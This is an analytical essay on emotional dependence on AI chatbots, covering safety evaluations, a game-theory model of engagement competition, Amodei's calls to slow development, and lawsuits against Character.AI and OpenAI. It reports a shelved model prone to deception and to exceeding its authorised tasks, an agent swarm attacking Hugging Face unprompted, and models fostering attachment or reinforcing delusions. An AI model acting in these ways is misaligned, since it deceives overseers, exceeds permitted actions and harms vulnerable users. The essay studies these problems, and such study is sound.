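4. Another language model checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that pass.

Suppose a user writes that they have cancelled dinner with their sister because they would rather talk to ChatGPT. A reply that expresses happiness about this should fail, while a friendly reply that asks whether it's too late to go should pass.

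Some of the tests start partway through a conversation, typically a very long one, that has been seeded with bad replies from earlier models, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.1. If those replies include possessive remarks, for example, the test shows whether the new model continues in the same style. This is a sensible design, since Meta's characters picked up emojis from earlier messages even when training did not reward them.

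OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from 3 October. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%, as The Decoder reports. Compliance on psychosis rose from 27% to 92%.

OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The 50% therefore does not mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies to attached users were bad.

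Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose that two models each give a bad reply in 10% of conversations, at random and independently of each other. On a test built from 100 of the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was evidently less extreme, because its old model still passed half the time, but some of the improvement could have come from this effect.

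OpenAI uses the same guides to train its models and to track their performance. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but a high score then mainly shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a healthy reply.

### Results for later models

Emotional reliance is hard to track across OpenAI's later releases. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from previously published scores, so readers cannot simply combine the figures into one trend. OpenAI also reports how scores change with the amount of reasoning a model does, instead of giving a single number.

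OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says the model responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. That combination matters because a model can look safe merely by refusing to discuss anything emotional. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health tests with simulated adversarial users but none devoted to emotional reliance.

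The research organisation Transluce published a broader comparison in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours, and language models judged how often each occurred.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. This drop is the best evidence that newer models can be safer for vulnerable users. But it concerns crises, and a model that handles a delusion well could still encourage someone to treat it as their only friend.

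These models came out at around the same time, yet their rates of reinforcing a delusion ranged from 2% to 36%. Differences in capability might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The 2024 models in *DarkBench* also varied widely in how often they tried to foster friendship with the user.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. For instance, recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. A model's safeguards could miss dependence in the same way. A request to draft tonight's message to a boyfriend looks like an ordinary writing task, even if it is the three-hundredth such request and the user no longer writes to him without help.

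### Relationships that last for months

A test that grades one reply at a time can't detect much of this harm. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night for eight months. Each night, its replies are kind, suggest calling a friend, and don't pressure the person to keep talking. Every reply would pass the test, but the person might still have stopped seeing their friends by the end of the eight months.

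Long simulated conversations help only a little, because they can show whether a model becomes clingier as the text gets longer, but not whether a real user loses sleep or lets friendships lapse between sessions. Most tests have also concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that this has left a gap in understanding how models handle the full range of mental health conversations, and presents a new test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Better coverage of everyday conversations will help, but researchers still need to follow real users to find out whether they become dependent.

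### Break reminders and age checks

Companies can also add protections outside the model. ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, which OpenAI says help to keep people's time with it "intentional and balanced". This explains the purpose of the reminders but isn't evidence that people take breaks. OpenAI could test their effect by showing them to a random half of willing users, then comparing how soon each group stopped and whether they were glad they stopped.

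A fixed reminder is the same for someone finishing a tax return and someone who has been arguing with an AI companion since midnight. A capable model with memory could do better. If a user had said they wanted to be asleep by eleven, it could mention this at half past ten and suggest a good place to stop. Memory might also make a companion harder to leave, so the effect would depend on how the developer chose to use it.

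Age checks are meant to keep minors off products meant for adults or give them a more restricted version. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, while OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that a check catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss ten minors and restrict 45 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. A company that tightens its check to catch more teenagers will tend to inconvenience more adults.

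Even a perfect age check would achieve little if the teenage version were unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra applied limits for under-18s more consistently than its predecessor. The following month, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. Both claims could be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough for teenagers.

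### Capability and aim

The best evidence that a developer's aim matters more than capability comes from studies that changed a model's behaviour without making it more capable. In their British trial, Kirk and colleagues made one Llama model warmer or colder, and the warmer versions produced more attachment. When Akbulut and colleagues piloted their study, they saw the chatbot intensifying the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial to prevent this.

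A model could be extremely good at changing minds and rarely try to keep anyone talking, so persuasive skill alone is weak evidence of how a model will use it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on a total of 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive, but Anthropic instructs Claude in its constitution not to foster excessive reliance.

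A company's training may reward something other than its stated aim. If it rewards approval, a more capable model will be better at finding the few users who approve of flattery. This makes the mismatch more harmful, and also harder to spot, because the model can behave well with everyone else.

The risk of emotional reliance seems to depend mainly on the developer's aim, and a more capable model is more effective at achieving it, whether that aim is good or bad. Compulsive use of coding agents may be an exception. Even if a developer only wants an agent that writes good code, each improvement gives another reason to continue to programmers who already find it hard to stop.

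## Whether competition defeats restraint

A developer that wants its chatbot to be good for people still has to sell it against rivals that may care less about this. AI companies compete for users' time, which rewards engagement, and they compete to build the most capable model, which rewards early release and short testing. Either kind of competition can worsen dependence, but a company may care a lot about one and very little about the other.

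### Competing for time and competing for capability

A company competing for people's time gains when they open its app more often and stay longer, so it has a reason to keep any feature that encourages this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) criticizes some of the largest technology companies for "cavalierly deploying AI companions" and cites Meta, whose internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Claypool blames pressure from investors, arguing that large companies are pushing companion-like products on the public because they are desperate for returns on their AI spending.

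Competition over capability affects dependence less directly. A company that releases a better model a month before its rivals wins customers and attention, and testing is one of the few stages it can shorten. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true of tests for dangerous knowledge, which a computer can run overnight, but automation can't shorten the months it takes to observe whether users stop seeing their friends.

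The two contests diverge most for a company that sells finished work. If a law firm pays a flat price for an agent that reviews contracts, an hour of idle chat uses the developer's computing power and earns it nothing. Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses, is much closer to this position than Character.AI is. But selling to businesses does not entirely remove the incentive to encourage compulsive use. Developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn more from a programmer who can't stop starting new tasks at two in the morning.

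### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers can show the logic behind the claim that competition defeats restraint. Two companies, A and B, sell similar chatbots. Each must choose between restraining itself and seeking engagement in ways that harm its users. The table shows what each earns.

| | B restrains | B seeks engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
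| A seeks engagement | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between seeking engagement and showing restraint. If B shows restraint, A earns 7 by seeking engagement and 5 by showing restraint. If B seeks engagement, A earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by showing restraint. A therefore earns more by seeking engagement whatever B does, and even an executive who hates manipulative design loses money by refusing to use it. B faces the same choice, so both companies end up with 3, although both would have earned 5 if they had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

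Now suppose that seeking engagement costs a company 3, perhaps through fines, lost customers or staff who resign. If only one company seeks engagement, it earns 4 instead of 7, less than the 5 it would earn by showing restraint. If both seek engagement, each earns nothing, but either could earn 2 by switching to restraint. Each company therefore earns more by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. If both do so, neither incurs the cost and each earns 5 instead of the 3 it earned before, so both should welcome the change.

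With a smaller cost of 1.5, one company would probably restrain itself while the other profits from its users' weaknesses. A company whose rival restrains itself earns more by seeking engagement (5.5 rather than 5), but a company whose rival already seeks engagement earns more by restraining itself (2 rather than 1.5). In this game, restraint is always the better choice only if the cost exceeds 2.

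All of this rests on several assumptions:

- Engagement raises profits.
- Users do not leave when they notice what a company is doing.
- There are only two companies, and they are alike.
- Each cares only about money.
- Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do.

The assumption about profits is doubtful for a product with a flat fee. If long conversations used so much computing power that a company seeking engagement alone earned only 4, neither company would want to be the first to abandon restraint, though once both had abandoned it, neither would want to return to it first.

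Real companies also choose repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. Suppose each company shows restraint until the other stops, after which both seek engagement forever. The company that stops first gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Continued restraint is worthwhile if the company values earnings in the next round at least half as much as earnings now. That doesn't require much patience, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing. A rival can see that ChatGPT has started to carry advertisements, but not which measure OpenAI used to choose between two versions of a model.

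### OpenAI under pressure in late 2025

OpenAI's behaviour in late 2025 resembles the game in some ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "code orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

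A target for daily users is better than a target for hours, because someone who asks one question a day counts the same as someone who chats all night. But it still rewards habitual use, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 had done well on daily return, among other measures. OpenAI kept working on safety under this pressure, and in the same month it reported its progress on emotional reliance. Still, the growth target gave employees a reason to worry if people found the chatbot less appealing.

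In November, Google released Gemini 3, a model that outperformed OpenAI's on many tests. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, he wanted "better use of user signals", meaning feedback from ordinary users. An earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst of the side effects.

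A rival's progress on capability led OpenAI to pay more attention to what its users liked. A company that has fallen behind on intelligence may be able to improve its chatbot's manner much faster than it can train a new model. But user signals also reveal slow and useless answers, and Altman's priorities included speed and reliability. Competition also delayed one of the changes critics feared most, because the code red postponed OpenAI's work on advertising for a few weeks.

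### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. In capability, this was an upgrade. But Digital Watch's *Altman warns of harmful AI use after model backlash* reports that many users complained that the new model gave shorter and less emotionally rich replies. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, while free users had only GPT-5.

Restoring the model only for people who paid makes more sense as a way to keep customers than as a response to distress. The company also had a humane reason to bring it back, because users were distressed and had received no warning. But free users could be just as distressed as subscribers, and a company concerned only with users' distress would have given them time to adjust too.

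OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which probably meant several hundred thousand people. These users were presumably among the most attached, so the decision took some resolve, but there were few enough of them that losing them would barely affect the business. Commercial pressure delayed this act of restraint by six months but did not prevent it.

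### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest paid plan. The tests began on 9 February. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be minors, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

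That last promise matters because advertising can make extra messages profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs half a cent in computing power. If a subscriber on a flat fee sends 1,000 extra messages, the company spends $5 and earns nothing more. If the company shows an advertisement every 20 messages and earns 20 cents from each advertisement, the same 1,000 messages bring in $10, leaving a profit of $5.

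Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the tests began and explained why in The New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not argue that advertising was immoral, but she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override those rules.

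Hitzig's resignation shows that someone who knew the company well took this danger seriously enough to leave her job, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Her argument is a prediction about what happens once revenue depends on attention, and the history of social media makes it reasonable. She also rejected the idea that the only choices were advertising and charging everyone. For example, businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access, or a company could give an independent body binding control over how it uses people's conversations.

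In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of advertising and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots. It argued that advertising would give the company an incentive to maximise the time people spend with Claude, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Altman called the campaign dishonest. He said that advertising lets OpenAI offer AI to people who can't pay for it, and that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people.

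Altman has a point about access, but it does not address the argument about incentives. Anthropic's position is easier for a company that sells mainly to businesses, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if most of its income came from consumers. Anthropic also left room to change its position, promising only to explain its reasons if it did. Its public refusal still has some value because people would notice if the company went back on it.

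### Restraint that cost something

In the game, a company gives up engagement if seeking it becomes expensive enough. This is roughly what happened at Character.AI, which announced in October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a small part of its audience, though probably a devoted one.

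One company's restraint may also do less good than it appears to. A teenager who can no longer talk to a character on one app can download another the same evening. In the game, a company that restrains itself alone earns 2 while its rival earns 7, partly because users move to the rival. If teenagers move too, Character.AI's decision protects them only to the extent that other companies do the same or some teenagers give up chatbots altogether.

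OpenAI showed restraint of another kind in September 2026. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more prone to deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but even a delay of weeks matters when rivals are releasing new models this quickly.

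OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence against the view that competition always defeats restraint. It is weaker evidence that companies will show restraint over dependence, because OpenAI shelved the model for deceiving people and exceeding its authority, not for making them attached to it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since a deceptive agent embarrasses the company and worries its business customers, whereas a model that people love too much does not cause the same alarm.

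Altman's account of when OpenAI should stop has the same gap. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that it can control the model, monitor it and align it with human intent. The company had already paused training for two weeks that summer to strengthen its safeguards. But a companion that does exactly what its user asks until three every morning could plausibly meet all of Altman's conditions, even if the user were addicted to it.

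### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping AI "or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that rivals and authoritarian countries would carry on regardless, and that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

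He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

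Ball (2026) calls the essay "a real reversal" in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. That is mostly right, though the change is smaller than the two quotations suggest. In January, Amodei already wanted to deny advanced chips to authoritarian countries so that democracies could use the time gained to build more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He changed his mind about how much companies in democracies could slow down and how urgently they needed to.

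His rivals responded warmly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. A few days earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across companies (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

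This is what one would expect from the game. Each company prefers mutual restraint to a race but is reluctant to restrain itself alone. A Lawfare article quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages such cooperation, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. An agreement to stop competing for users' time could raise the same worry.

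*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's November essay as a second part to the call for a slowdown. The essay adds proposals for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones, and govern the overall pace of progress. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

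Amodei answers the claim that competition defeats restraint with what he calls the Race to the Top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

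In the game, this penalises irresponsible companies with the loss of recruits. The penalty could work against practices that make users dependent, but only those that outsiders can see. A candidate can turn down a company because it sells advertisements, but will find it much harder to turn one down for choosing its models by how many users came back the next day.

### The critics' replies

Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and believes that Amodei is sincere. But he argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose severe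 penalties. An evaluator whom a company invites in, and who may hope to work there, is in a much weaker position. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) concludes that the industry can't be relied on to curb its own excesses.

Others doubt that Anthropic is slowing down much. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The six-week delay came afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model behind that estimate is slightly too pessimistic. He supports many of Amodei's proposals but wants to pause AI research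 as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) objects to the Race to the Top itself. He argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence induces its rivals to race too, and that its safety practices are too weak to justify this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's concession that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the world needs.

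The arguments about who will reach superintelligence first have little to do with dependence, but Karpf's complaint applies directly. A company that profits from engagement is badly placed to decide how much is too much, even if its chief executive is sincere.

### Whether slower progress would reduce dependence

Amodei does not include dependence among his reasons for slowing down. At the start of the September essay, he lists the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. None of the five principles for legislation in the November essay is specifically about dependence. The omission is striking because eight months earlier he had asked whether ordinary business could leave most people "addicted" to AI in some way. His case for a slower pace comes closest to the subject when he says that society should have a say in how people use AI and needs time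 to deliberate.

Some of his proposals could help anyway. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments. With an employee's access, they could look at how OpenAI chose between versions of its model to test its promise not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Ball quotes Amodei's admission that when Anthropic publishes reports on its own models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This applies at least as well to figures on dependence. But evaluators would have to ask for those figures, and their main task is to look for models that deceive people or escape control.

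Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This may matter more for dependence than anything he says about pace, because liability directly affects the cost of seeking engagement.

Slower growth in capability would probably do little by itself to prevent dependence, since people could still become dependent on the models they already have. *The Adolescence is Already Here* argues that some of the indirect effects Amodei fears, such as changes in how people think, decide and relate to one another, are already visible with existing models. Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o after a more capable model arrived, which supports this.

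The delays under discussion also come at the wrong time for studying dependence. If a company postpones training, researchers cannot study how people react to the finished model, because it does not exist yet. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors but could still sell it to the public. A delay between the first users and general release would be more useful. A company could offer a new model to a random sample of willing adults for three months and see whether they slept less, saw fewer people or broke their own limits more often than people using the old one.

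A slowdown could even intensify the competition for users' time. If companies can't compete by building cleverer models, they may compete harder on personality, memory and charm, which are easier to change. Businesses that buy finished work would not care much about these traits, but people choosing between equally clever companions might. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post arguing for a slower pace, raises the concern that the two leading companies are driven by competition and the need to pay off their debts. Those debts would not shrink during a slowdown, and a company with less progress to sell might try to make the money by getting users to spend more time with its products.

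There are also arguments for slowing down. Developers could use some of the time gained to train models to handle vulnerable users better. Researchers would have a chance to finish a year-long study before the product it describes becomes obsolete. And if better coding agents are harder to stop using, slower progress should directly slow the growth of compulsive use among programmers.

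## Whether laws and lawsuits can change the design

In the game with two companies, restraint becomes more profitable once seeking engagement costs enough. Courts can raise that cost by making companies pay for past harm, and legislatures can raise it by setting rules in advance. Lawsuits have already changed some products, mostly for minors. Most American statutes so far require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond when a user is suicidal. These statutes largely leave companies free to keep adults talking for as long as possible.

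### What a plaintiff has to prove

American plaintiffs rely mainly on four legal theories, the details of which vary between states. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses all four against OpenAI.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | How it could apply to addictive design |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits or were avoidable with a reasonable alternative design, and the defect caused harm | A companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving when it could simply say goodbye |
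| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and harm resulted | Nobody told parents that teenagers might find the product hard to stop using |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused foreseeable harm | A company released a model without testing whether it fosters dependence |
| Consumer deception | A claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to their detriment | A company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing that some could not stop |

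Florida brings its design-defect claim under strict liability, so it need not prove carelessness. Its case is stronger if a safer design was available, which is easy to show for some features and very hard for others. A polite goodbye is easy to build, and Flourish already used one. The alternative to a story that is simply too absorbing is much less clear. Florida argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", but that gives an engineer little idea of how much memory or warmth would have been acceptable.

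Deception is probably the easiest legal theory for a state to use, because the state doesn't have to find an addicted person and prove what caused the addiction. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. However, a company can stop deceiving people by changing its advertising, for example by warning that its chatbot is hard to put down, without changing the chatbot's design.

Florida also relies on its law against unfair practices, which covers substantial injuries that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that are not outweighed by benefits. The law applies unusually well to addictive design because someone who tried to stop and failed has a good argument that they could not avoid the injury.

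### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users like her son, and that it passed itself off as a real person and even a lover. She also alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

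In May 2025, Judge Conway of the federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in the app, as opposed to "ideas or expressions within the app". She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

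Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and told him that it understood him in a way his family did not. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations and given the model humanlike features that increased engagement and made users attached to it.

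OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also says he got around the warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. The case is ongoing.

In both cases, the parents use dependence to explain why their teenage son was so vulnerable to what a chatbot told him, but they are suing over his death. Most people who depend on a chatbot will never suffer such serious harm, and a lawyer would have much less reason to take a case about lost sleep and neglected friends.

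Other families and users have sued since. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which Meetali Jain founded, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 and, according to the suit, had no history of mental health problems. The other two concern adults who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The organisation expects all three to join a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco.

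### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The most important verdict on addictive design concerns social media. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court only as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. It set damages at $6 million, half of them punitive. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

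K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that features such as autoplay had harmed her, whatever she was watching. In June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. A higher court could still reverse the verdict.

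In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle a separate case about a week into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. A coalition of 51 state and territorial attorneys general supported the settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the proposed terms, which still needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either one. By default, Meta would also stop sending them notifications at night and during the school day. An independent auditor could take concerns to the states.

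Part of the settlement depends on Meta's competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's payment also rises from $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta would risk losing teenagers to its rivals if it accepted the stricter limits alone, but much less so if the rivals accepted them too. The extra $4.9 billion also gives the states a good reason to pursue those rivals. A similar arrangement could suit companion apps, since teenagers can switch between them just as easily.

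### The states against Character.AI and OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In October the state revealed previously secret parts of its complaint, which describe conversations from 2025 where characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour and notes that the company has since added safeguards. The new details support Kentucky's claim that the app was dangerous much more than its claim that the app was addictive, because a character that insults people would presumably drive many of them away.

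On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has caused "behavioral addiction" in teenagers, and that its memory feature, which was on by default, increased engagement by simulating a personal connection with users. Most of the complaint is about other harms, such as violence, suicide and unreliable answers. When Florida weighs ChatGPT's risks against its benefits, it includes Altman's warnings about human extinction. A narrower case about features that make ChatGPT hard to leave would be easier to test, though it would attract less attention.

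The complaint refers to two shootings whose alleged perpetrators reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax.

Regulators have also asked companies for information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

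On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

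Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information while sometimes discouraging them from sharing it with parents or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI replied that it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children.

No court has yet found any of these states' claims to be true. Sycophancy by itself will not prove that OpenAI meant to make people dependent, since it can also come from training on users' approval. Intent matters less for a negligence claim, where the states could argue that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy before releasing its April 2025 update.

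### How the defences have fared

Character.AI's main defence against Garcia was that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. It argued that courts have consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims that speech led a minor to suicide. According to AEI, an American think tank, it also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech.

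Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes her as clearly uncomfortable with the question. The case settled, which left the question open for other courts.

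The distinction between design and content works well for autoplay, which does the same thing whatever video comes next, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. The remark "I exist solely for you, remember?" is content, but a company may also have trained its model in a way that makes such remarks more likely. A court could treat that training as the company's conduct, or it could decide that a ban on clingy remarks restricts speech. This difficulty affects claims that a chatbot was too warm much more than claims about notifications, time limits or choosing a model by how many users return.

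Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Judge Kuhl ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars claims about addictive design features, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta says such claims are an improper way around Section 230 and expects to win on appeal.

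Section 230 seems a poor fit for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies. Stan says that courts have already rejected it as a defence for chatbots. But the ruling in *Garcia* was about free speech and whether the app was a product, so it is too early to call the matter settled. Character.AI might have a somewhat better argument for protection than OpenAI, because its users write many of the characters.

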